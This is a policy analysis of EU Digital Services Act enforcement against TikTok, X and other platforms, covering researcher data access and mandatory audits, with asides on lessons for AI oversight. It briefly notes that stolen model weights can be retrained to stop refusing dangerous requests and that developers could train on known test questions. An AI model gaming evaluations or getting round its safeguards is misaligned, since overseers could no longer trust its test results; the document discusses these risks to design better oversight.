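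Article 34 of the DSA obliges TikTok to analyse diligently both the actual and the foreseeable effects of its service, including the influence of its recommender system. A company that doesn't do this has broken the law even if its product later turns out to be harmless, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed has made anyone ill. Much of the evidence is therefore in the company's own report, and anyone can check part of it in the published version.

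*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. But it gives little information on how often similar videos follow a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, or whether they keep people on the app for longer. TikTok rates "Online Engagement Risks" as a single category, at medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them.

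The evidence for that improvement is weak. TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. The number of removals therefore can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people have adopted the tools it offers users, but not what effect the tools had. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Finding these serious faults took no access to the algorithm. TikTok may have better internal data, but it would then have to explain why it left them out of the assessment.

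It makes sense for the law to require the company to assess risks before anyone has proved harm, because the company has the data and can run the experiments. If a regulator had to prove harm first, the company would be better off not investigating, since its own studies could become evidence against it. A duty to assess removes much of the advantage of not investigating. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to advanced AI models, which might cause harm so large that nobody would want to wait for proof.

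The natural remedy for a poor risk assessment is a better one, since a poor assessment doesn't show that the feed is dangerous. But the Commission wants a redesign, and for that it relies mainly on Article 35, which requires effective measures against the risks. To show that TikTok's measures are ineffective, the Commission needs evidence of what users still see after TikTok has applied them, so it must answer at least the first part of the causal question. Its secret tests matter most for this claim, which is probably also the one TikTok has the best chance of contesting. The finding of inadequate assessment looks considerably harder to contest.

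Dittmer, by contrast, objects that the DSA relies on companies' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without first having set clear standards. She wants binding design rules, with companies having to prove that they comply. The July findings show the appeal of such rules, because anyone can check whether a 15-year-old's videos are visible to strangers, and the Commission has published guidelines on protecting minors against which to judge the answer. There is no comparable standard for an "adequate" assessment of a rabbit hole. The Commission had already moved towards binding design rules before Dittmer wrote. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and officials said that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision.

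### Why there is still no decision

By early December 2026 the main case had been open for more than 33 months. TikTok's commitments had settled the advertising part, but the Commission had made no final decision on design, minors or the feed, and had ordered no interim measures. In February, Amnesty International demanded faster action in *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026). The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complained in November that users remain exposed while the investigation continues, although the DSA would let the Commission intervene before it ends. It added that the Commission had been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 without reaching even a preliminary finding.

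The DSA sets no deadline for these cases. When the Commission opened this one, it said the length would depend on the case's complexity, how far TikTok cooperated, and the company's rights of defence. Exercising those rights takes time at each stage, and TikTok has had to start a new defence for each set of findings because the Commission has issued them one subject at a time.

The prospect of court review also encourages caution. TikTok has persuaded the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision on its supervisory fee because of a procedural mistake, and it has promised to fight the findings on addictive design. A decision against the For You feed would be the first of its kind, so the Commission has good reason to make sure its case can withstand an appeal. The fine could also be far larger than the Commission's fines so far. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue,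 but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the 6% cap at about $11 billion.

The Commission may also prefer a settlement. According to Stroebele Romero, it told reporters in November that TikTok had been cooperative and that the Commission wanted to fix the problem rather than impose a fine. Binding commitments, if they are strong enough, would probably change the feed sooner than a fine followed by years of appeals. The two sides disagree widely in public, but TikTok has settled with the Commission twice before.

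Rights of defence are a weaker explanation for the lack of interim measures, because the law provides those measures for urgent cases. When the Commission threatened to impose one on TikTok Lite, TikTok suspended the app's rewards within two days. An interim measure against the main feed would force TikTok to change the core of an app with well over 100 million European users before it had answered the full case, and the Commission would have to show urgency as well as serious harm. That would have been difficult in 2024, before the Commission had its test results. It now has them, but a judge might well ask why a problem under investigation since February 2024 has only now become urgent.

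## Data access for outside researchers and the fine on X

The Commission keeps the methods behind its TikTok tests secret, so nobody outside the case can repeat the tests. Outside researchers can run their own studies, though, and Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get data from designated services. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes both. Under paragraph 12, researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public on its service, such as posts anyone can see. Under paragraph 4, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain data that the company holds internally. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research body, gives recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. Under both paragraphs, the research must concern what the DSA calls systemic risks in the EU.

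### Public data

Although anyone can view public posts in an app, a study of how a rumour spreads may need millions of them, far more than people can collect by hand. Researchers either use the company's API or scrape the service, using software to copy what the pages display. A company can obstruct both methods by returning incomplete data through the API and forbidding scraping in its terms of service.

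According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), the companies decide for themselves which formats, account types and historical records count as public. Earlier research indicated that the data they supply differs from what ordinary users see. Companies also reject many applicants, though fewer than before. In disclosures under the EU's code on disinformation, TikTok reported an acceptance rate of 34% for the second half of 2024 and 76% for the first half of 2025, and YouTube reported a rise from 33% to 61% over the same period.

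### A vetted request, step by step

Researchers have been able to request internal data only since the end of October 2025, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Each company must first publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, and suggest how they could access it. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, considers the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial so far, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk from that September.

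The regulation's examples of such data include what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature by giving each to a different group of users. A vetted researcher could therefore ask TikTok for results from the control group that did not receive its changes meant to make feeds less repetitive.

An application must show that every researcher belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. The researchers must also disclose their funding, justify the data and the period they ask for, explain how they will protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They can file with their own country's regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, but only the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base can decide on the application. For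 most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access, and it publishes a summary. The DSA lets the company object on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose an alternative when it objects. The Commission's regulation treats commercial concerns as a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not as an automatic reason to refuse it.

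If the regulator rejects a company's objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Regulator where the company is based | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Objection to the reasoned request | Company | 15 days |
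| Decision on the objection | Regulator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 working days from the request |
| Mediation | Both | at most 40 working days |

These periods add up to nearly eight months, without any extension or court case.

For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The company or a third party may run it. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access, and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply documents such as codebooks and records of changes, and it may not restrict standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request allows it.

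Regulators had received 49 applications under the procedure by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in mid-September that they had not yet approved any, so almost eleven months after the procedure opened, no researcher had used it to obtain internal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how they and a colleague asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish authority refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven points. It did not prove that the team's members were university researchers, because the supporting documents were not in one of the Irish authority's official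 languages. The other four failings concerned commercial independence, data security, the justification for the data and time frames, and what the team would publish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, when it was a request for a legal decision that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. This is sensible, but it favours large universities. Two of the three applicants had already taken part in a pilot scheme for this kind of access. If applicants with that preparation fail on paperwork, the regulators need to publish clearer instructions. The Dutch and Irish regulators have since issued guidance.

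### The first fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes it as a case about transparency duties. The split of the fine comes from *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025):

- €45 million for the blue checkmark, which had once shown that Twitter had verified an account and which X now sells. The Commission found that this deceives users and exposes them to scams.
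- €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
- €35 million for an archive of advertisements that researchers could not search or use reliably.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the second breach. Marsh and Seiling work for organisations that press for more access, and X had refused data to one of these organisations, AlgorithmWatch, but their account draws closely on the text of the decision. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees assessed applications part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another.

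Researchers whose applications X approved received roughly the same data that anyone could buy from it for $5,000 a month. X also rejected researchers who were outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation, although Article 40(12) excludes neither group. It interpreted the law's purpose as covering only research exclusively about the EU, so it could reject someone studying election disinformation worldwide. The Commission disagreed, holding that research qualifies if it contributes to understanding risks in the EU, even when it also covers other places.

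The Commission's finding with the widest effect is that a company may not use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data. Researchers don't need permission first, though the company may block them until they show that they qualify. Scraping lets researchers check whether the official API leaves anything out.

X argued, among other things, that the Commission had not issued the guidance companies needed. This argument has some merit. Marsh and Seiling report that researchers, too, had criticised the Commission for responding so little to their complaints, and much of the detailed standard became public only with the decision. But a lack of guidance hardly explains five months without a process. The Commission did drop one objection, about how long X's access lasted.

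The Commission used X's internal documents and its exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts to make its case on researchers' access. The case took almost two years, including 17 months after the preliminary findings, which is slow for a dispute about application forms and data quotas. Part of the reason is procedural. In the decision, the Commission takes about six pages just to answer X's complaints about access to the case file.

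X then had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 for the other two breaches, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026.

### The court challenge

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two American holding companies and Elon Musk personally, so there are three parallel actions. X and X Holdings filed one, Musk another and X.AI Holdings the third. According to EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026), X.AI Holdings makes eight legal arguments and asks the court to release the company from liability if the decision stands. The pending cases are the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach the court.

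Who counts as the provider matters to any inspectorate that deals with international groups. The cap on a DSA fine depends on whether "worldwide turnover" covers the platform, its holding company or everything the owner controls. AI developers often belong to groups with other large businesses, and their parent companies may have few assets in the inspectorate's region.

### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

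In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, for Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok had breached the same duty by making researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law, and asked regulators to clarify how the two obligations fit together. Meta denied any breach.

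In May 2026, the Commission could name two completed cases on researchers' access to data: binding commitments from AliExpress and the fine on X. As far as the public record shows, it has still not issued a decision on its access findings against Meta and TikTok after more than a year.

### The reaction in Washington

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and leaders of groups that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. Some of these groups do the kind of research that Article 40 supports.

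The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the confidential decision by subpoena and published it on 28 January 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). The committee's staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) says that the committee has subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments, and accuses the Commission of "weaponizing" the DSA. The committee's wider investigation is about whether foreign laws lead companies to censor speech inside the United States.

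The charge of censorship does not fit this fine well, because the Commission penalised X for a misleading badge, a bad advertising archive and obstacles to research, none of which concerns what users may post. The charge has more force against other parts of the DSA. The duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vague, and a company worried about fines might remove lawful posts to be safe. *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*, a reply from the German internet research institute HIIG, says that many of the accusations misrepresent the law and others misunderstand it. It accepts that there are individual problems in enforcement but argues that critics generalise from them.

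The figures also do not suggest that the Commission singles out American companies. Peers counts nearly half of the companies with designated services as non-American, and the two larger fines were on AliExpress and Temu, both Chinese-owned marketplaces.

The US government's case in court is mainly about jurisdiction. The US Department of Justice announced on 24 September, in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), that it had asked to support X and Musk. It objects that the Commission looked behind the corporate structure to reach Musk and companies with no connection to the service. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate spoke of American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description doesn't fit every addressee of the decision, since the first is X's own Irish company. The objection about Musk's other companies is more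 serious, and the judges will have to address it whether or not they let the United States intervene.

The Commission answered the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate to protect its citizens, and that the Commission enforced its rules objectively and had a solid case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported the same message.

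A regional AI inspectorate would face this kind of pressure with more at stake, because governments treat leading AI developers as strategic assets. A foreign company's home legislature may be able to use subpoenas like these to obtain and publish anything the inspectorate writes to the company. Publication of a decision about checkmarks is embarrassing, but it could be dangerous if a letter describes how to get past a model's safeguards. Inspectors would therefore need to keep such details out of ordinary correspondence and show them to the company in person or on a controlled system.

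### What independent researchers add

Outside researchers add most to the Commission's work when they don't need the company's help. Amnesty International used test accounts to find TikTok's rabbit holes without any internal data, and X's refusal to give researchers access became evidence against it. There are also many more researchers than the Commission could hire. A survey by Coimisiún na Meán in spring 2025 drew answers from 116 of them, about three times as many people as ECAT employed. They can also study risks the Commission has not examined. Weller points out that the risks of search engines have been studied far less than those of social networks.

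The route to internal data has not yet given researchers more access. Almost every important application goes to one national regulator, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that incomplete applications take up room in a long queue there. A new regional body could avoid this by vetting researchers itself. It would also need a way to test whether companies supply complete data. Weller recommends combining company data with scraping and with data that users donate from their own accounts, which would let researchers compare the company's data with what people actually saw.

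### Why AI models are harder to open up

Public data has a fairly easy counterpart in AI, because anyone can query a released model. A law could give researchers free bulk access and forbid developers from closing researchers' accounts for probing the model's weaknesses, much as the Commission told X to permit scraping. This access would show how the public version behaves, but not what the model can do without its safeguards, or anything about unreleased models.

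For that, researchers may need to work with the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies them, and has enough hardware, can run the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a researcher lost a set of TikTok viewing histories, it would be a serious breach of privacy, but nobody could use them to run TikTok. Stolen weights give the thief a working model, and no regulator can call them back. (Some developers publish their weights, and for those models the problem doesn't arise.)

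A secure environment would help, because researchers could run tests on the weights without being able to copy them. Choosing who should operate it is difficult. A developer running the environment could see every test and prepare its next model for them. If another organisation ran it, that organisation would also have to guard the weights, which criminals and foreign intelligence services want.

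Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, also conflict with the DSA's rule that vetted researchers must publish their results. A full report of a successful test might contain usable instructions. Publishing the questions is also a problem, because developers could train a model on them, and a good score would mean little. Goanta and Iamnitchi see a milder form of this conflict in platform research and suggest that very sensitive work may need new kinds of peer review. For AI, a small group of cleared reviewers could read the complete results while the public gets the conclusion and an outline of the method. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so the developer should have no say in choosing them.

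The DSA's timetable for vetted requests would also be too slow for models that developers replace within months.

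## Mandatory independent audits: the rules and the results

Auditors see companies' internal data every year under the DSA, while outside researchers are still waiting for it. Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act at least once a year. The audit covers duties ranging from publishing a point of contact to reducing what the DSA calls systemic risks, as well as any voluntary code of conduct the company has signed under the Act. Companies have now published three rounds of audit reports.

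The arrangement would appeal to any AI inspectorate with a small staff, because the audited companies pay for the work and large professional firms supply the auditors. Its value depends on what the auditors check.

### Access and independence

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Before the audit starts, the company must explain its relevant algorithms, describe its internal controls (the procedures it uses to comply with the law) and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. The auditor can interview engineers and data scientists. On paper, the auditor gets about as much access as the Commission itself can demand, without anyone having to open a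 case.

Article 37 bars a firm from auditing a company if it has sold that company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. No firm may audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. A firm that audits the company's accounts may still do the DSA audit. The company must check that its auditor meets the conditions, and the Commission has no formal role in the choice. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, points out that many of the first auditors already had business relationships with the companies, and that few firms have the mix of skills the law requires.

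### From evidence to verdict

An auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, about whether the company complies. Limited assurance, a weaker standard, would only require the auditor to report that it had found no sign of serious error. The auditor first estimates the risk of reaching the wrong verdict, since the duty may be hard for this kind of service to meet, and both the company's controls and the auditor's own procedures may miss mistakes. The auditor must gather more evidence where the risk is higher.

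Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse whether it complies with each duty, including how its algorithms affect compliance. They have to test compliance directly, for instance by experimenting on an algorithm, only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test necessary, so an audit can be completed without any experiment on the recommender system. For direct tests, the regulation's preamble suggests simulated environments, scraping and adversarial testing, and it mentions chat functions built on large language models.

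For each obligation, the auditor gives one of three audit opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it can't reach reasonable assurance either way, it must explain why, and auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion. The overall opinion matches the worst individual one, so a company with one negative opinion out of 80 gets the same negative overall opinion as a company with 80 negatives.

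Under this rule, the overall opinion can hide large differences in compliance. In the first round, Apple's App Store met 77 of its 81 applicable requirements and Booking.com met 33 of 80, by Zornetta's count, yet both received a negative overall opinion.

A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own, and the European Commission treats audits as one source of information among several. For every opinion short of positive, the auditor must recommend specific improvements and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that either accepts the recommendations or explains why it doesn't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive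 the full text.

The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, and the reports became public in November 2024, about 15 months later. For ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, the newest designated services, the first audited period begins in January 2027, and the auditors have until January 2028 to finish.

### Three rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the fullest comparison of the first two rounds. KPMG sells these audits and carried out three of the first 19, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its figures are still useful because few others have reviewed every report.

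| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Other overall results | Wikipedia not negative | Stripchat positive; Snapchat positive with comments; none for Facebook and Instagram |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

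The first-round total of 18 negative opinions comes from *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's own magazine, Compact. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, also found that only Wikipedia avoided a negative opinion. KPMG's later benchmark gives the negative share as 84%, which would be 16. Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have been in the second round but had published no audit report by December 2025.

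The third round of reports appeared in late November 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a public library they built to let AI assistants search the reports and cite the relevant pages, which may help because each report runs to hundreds of pages. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, this round also adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation to the audits. KPMG's count of the second round came out about two months after the reports, so a similar count of the third is likely in early 2027.

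Some of the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is probably progress, but KPMG's percentages exclude every obligation on which the auditor gave no verdict, and auditors often gave none where the Commission was investigating. The average therefore often omits the riskiest duties of the most closely watched companies. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion to having the highest share of them. Part of that change may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's 2025 auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation within the article.

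Zornetta's table for the first round gives different figures, with 89% of the 1,195 verdicts "in compliance" and only 3% "not compliant". Ten services with a negative overall opinion have no "not compliant" entry, so "partly compliant" must include verdicts that the auditors treated as negative. The reports badly need a common format, since two careful readers of the same reports can arrive at failure rates of 3% and 11%.

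Auditors also did not always follow the rule for overall opinions. In 2025, X received a negative overall opinion although none of its individual opinions was negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of Commission investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. By then, X had replaced its first, more critical auditor, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

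Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms conducted nearly all the first-round audits. Zornetta attributes nine audits to EY, but the services listed come to ten: the App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and five Google services. Deloitte audited four services and KPMG three. Only X and Wikipedia used other firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI respectively.

### What companies failed

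KPMG gives negative shares for both years for many obligations. These are some of the highest, along with two that fell sharply.

| Obligation | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported, and how to contest it (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Suspend people who keep filing unfounded reports or complaints (Article 23(2)) | 15% | 25% |
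| Tell users the outcome of their complaints (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% |
| Publish figures on disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" (Article 22(1)) | 0% | 23% |
| Publish figures on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
| Handle reports of illegal content promptly and carefully (Article 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
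| Offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38) | 22% | 0% |

An auditor can check most of these duties one case at a time, by establishing whether the company sent the notice and using the records to see how long it took.

Audit results were very different for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. On Article 34(1), the core duty to assess risks, 5% of opinions in 2025 were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and in 18% of cases the auditor gave no verdict. On Article 35(1), which requires companies to reduce the risks, 9% were negative. These two articles are central to the Commission's cases against Temu, TikTok and Meta. KPMG attributes the many comments to the articles' broad and subjective wording. An auditor needs more confidence to declare that a company has misjudged its effect on society than to suggest better documentation.

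One auditor did judge a design directly. It gave a service a negative opinion under Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces, for using infinite scroll and time-limited promotional offers. KPMG doesn't name the service. A few months later, the Commission objected to infinite scroll on TikTok under different articles, so auditors can evidently spot such problems when they look for them.

Auditors issued no negative opinions on the recommender-system duties, compared with between 13% and 25% the year before, depending on the duty. But those duties only require companies to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer users certain choices, so a feed can satisfy all of them and still steer a teenager towards more and more harmful content.

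### How auditors examined algorithms

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied what auditors reported doing when a duty concerned an algorithm. They compared four first-round reports totalling about 180 pages, three by EY on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and one by KPMG on TikTok. Two team members read each report in full. For three sets of duties, the team recorded how the auditor had checked the company, what evidence the auditor cited and what the auditor concluded.

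| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole audited period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or figures | Accepted the age users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Left age detection unexamined because of the Commission's investigation |
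| Target no ads using sensitive data such as health or religion | Confirmed that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The auditors checked compliance with the same legal text in different ways. For the first duty, EY checked whether YouTube's controls had an effect, but on Facebook it checked only whether the controls existed. The YouTube check didn't measure how large the effect was or whether it lasted. None of the checks on sensitive data would detect a system that inferred someone's illness from the videos they watched.

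Solarova and colleagues also noticed that companies seemed to get worse results when their auditors were more candid. KPMG admitted that it couldn't follow all the changes to TikTok's recommender system and gave TikTok a negative opinion, although under the Commission's rules missing evidence should lead to no verdict rather than a negative one. EY gave YouTube a positive opinion without providing statistics to support its claim about the platform's age detection. If candour does lead to worse results, companies have a reason to hire auditors who disclose less.

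The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. They had only the public versions of the reports, without the confidential annexes, so they know what the auditors described but not everything the auditors did. They did not interview any auditors, and the reports came from the first year of audits. Members of the team also do the kind of behavioural testing the study recommends.

Holznagel, a second critic who read most of the first-round reports, reached a similar view in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. He found that EY's report on YouTube expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and that KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, but to confirm that the factors in its recommender system matched the public description. That is a useful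 check on YouTube's honesty, but it does not assess the system's effects on users.

Holznagel accepts that the regulation requires direct tests only when an auditor has reasonable doubts. But researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have reported problems with recommender systems for years, and it is hard to see how an auditor who had read their reports could have no doubts.

### Paperwork and behaviour: a worked example

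The Digital Services Act bans showing minors ads based on profiling. A video app might claim to switch off personalised ads for every account with a stated age under 18.

An auditor who checks the paperwork can miss ad targeting of minors. The auditor reads the policy, interviews the responsible manager, finds the line of code that turns personalisation off, and opens an account for a 15-year-old to confirm that the setting is off. The auditor then gives a positive opinion. But another part of the ad system might still group viewers by the videos they watch and sell access to those groups. This wouldn't be in the policy, and the manager might not know about it.

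Solarova and colleagues outline a test of the system itself. Investigators create two sets of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account searches for and watches videos about its assigned interest, then uses the app for up to an hour a day for 20 days while software records the ads. If the app doesn't show the minors' accounts significantly fewer ads about their interests than the adults' accounts, the investigators conclude that it is profiling minors.

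The rule for interpreting the result needs improvement, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, among accounts interested in gaming, 30 of every 100 ads shown to adults are about games. If the figure for minors is 29, the switch apparently does very little. If it is 20, the app passes because minors see clearly fewer gaming ads, but 20 could still be far more than they would see without profiling.

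A third set of accounts, for minors who watch a random mix of videos, would settle this. If 10 of every 100 ads they see are about games, then 20 of every 100 for the young gamers is strong evidence of profiling. Investigators would first have to exclude ads that merely match the video playing next to them, since choosing an ad by its surroundings isn't profiling. They would also need many accounts. With only a handful, a real difference between minors and adults might not be statistically significant, in which case an innocent company would fail under the original rule.

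Real cases show the same gap between documents and behaviour. An earlier study cited by Solarova and colleagues examined the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, the stated reason was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor checking whether TikTok provides explanations would have found them. In an example from Holznagel, campaigners had complained that Facebook doesn't keep users on the feed without profiling after they choose it. EY did not raise the problem in its report, though anyone could have discovered it by selecting the option and coming back later.

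Behavioural tests also have weaknesses. Investigators must build software for each platform, scripted accounts behave less naturally than people, and other teams often struggle to reproduce the results. The tests also can't establish whether a company has enough moderators or a competent compliance officer. Solarova and colleagues therefore want them to supplement conventional audits, not replace them. Behavioural tests would work somewhat better for AI models, because a tester can put the same questions to a model thousands of times without simulating a teenage user.

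### Checking the companies' published figures

Zornetta examined whether auditors could do a simpler task, verifying the numbers in companies' transparency reports. Designated services must regularly publish figures on their content moderation. Platforms, but not search engines, must also send the Commission a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content, for inclusion in a public database. Anyone can therefore compare the figures in a platform's reports with the decisions in the database.

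The 19 first-round audits found plenty of errors:

- Deloitte applied Zalando's own counting methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published.
- Booking.com had misreported the number of orders it received from national authorities about illegal products. Its records were so poor that the auditor could not rely on its controls.
- LinkedIn had no list of the steps and systems that produced its figures, so the auditor could reach no conclusion about them.
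- YouTube had sent 14% of its statements to the database later than its own four-day limit.

Auditors can make checks that outsiders can't. Zalando's auditor, for example, recalculated the published figure instead of relying on it, which required the company's internal data.

But few auditors compared the transparency reports with the database. X's report listed 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service, but none of X's statements in the database recorded the use of automated means. X's auditor still found that X had complied with the duty to submit statements. The auditor apparently checked only that X was submitting them, not whether they were complete or accurate.

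Of the 17 platforms with this duty, ten passed, five fell wholly or partly short, and two received no verdict because of Commission investigations. The result for X suggests that the count of ten may be too high.

Zornetta recommends that companies explain how their totals relate to the individual entries in the database, and that auditors be required to compare the two. If a platform reports 10,000 removals for hate speech and claims that software detected 80% of them, the database should contain about 8,000 matching entries. A computer can check this in minutes. An AI inspectorate could likewise ask for both totals and the detailed records behind them. For example, a developer's figure for training compute should agree with its logs of how many chips it used and for how long.

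### Whose standard?

The DSA often uses words such as "timely", "frequently" and "effective", which an auditor must interpret before deciding whether a company complies. The regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its own benchmarks. If the company meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the preamble calls for an opinion of "positive with comments", so a company that sets an easy target can still expect to pass.

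The reports show some of these targets. Holznagel found that Facebook defines "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours. It considers users to break the rules "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours in the country concerned. Meta treated the age a user gave as establishing their age with "reasonable certainty".

Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide legal interpretations. Its report on Facebook mostly repeated the text of the law as the audit criterion and added Meta's definition where there was one. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called a definition inadequate. He argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, so they can use a company's benchmarks to measure compliance but not to determine what the law requires. His is the better reading of the Act, although the Commission's regulation makes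 the auditors' approach easy to defend.

Critics also complain about how little the reports disclose. Scott wrote that they reduced complex processes to a few lines, without explaining how auditors had gathered their information or whether companies had resisted. A year later KPMG still found that only some reports gave the testing approach for each obligation.

The auditors reply that the law is new and unspecific. Compact points out that the Commission issued the final audit rules after the first audited year had begun, and that many platforms had little experience of formal controls or audits of this kind. It also notes that companies can define terms like "user friendly" for themselves. In the Commission's 2023 consultation, major audit firms had already objected to having to define the criteria, warning that it would make reports harder to compare and could undermine their independence.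 One response asked for limited assurance instead of reasonable assurance.

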